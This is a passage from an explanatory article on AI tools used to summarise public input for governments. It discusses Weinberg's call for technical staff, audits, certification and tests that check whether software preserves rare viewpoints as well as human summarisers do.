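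New models appear faster than researchers can recruit thousands of people to test them, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and recruit people only when those checks find something unusual. They intend to validate the simulation against experiments first. The Korean results suggest that this validation is essential, because a simulation that gets people's opinions wrong could miss a harmful model.

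### Who would check the tools

Some public bodies already use AI to summarise what people tell them. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but governments lack the capacity to govern them.

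Most public institutions have few staff who can evaluate such software, so they depend on private suppliers. They often waive or make poor use of their right to audit it. There is no international standard for AI in public deliberation, although there is one for election technology. Weinberg wants governments to hire technical staff, fund open-source platforms and support a certification scheme. Organisers would also have to show participants the summary and let them correct it before it reached officials.

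Weinberg is too confident about the technology. Software can sort thousands of comments, but the Habermas Machine's results come from groups of five, and Habermolt's agents often sounded alike. Still, these weaknesses strengthen the argument for public oversight. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might put them under a general heading such as "community impact", and neither the residents nor the officials would notice.

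Weinberg would bar any tool that protects uncommon views less well than human summarisers do. A city could test this by giving the software and a team of people the same sample of comments and counting the rare concerns each summary kept. The city would need staff who know how to design the test and a contract that lets them run it.
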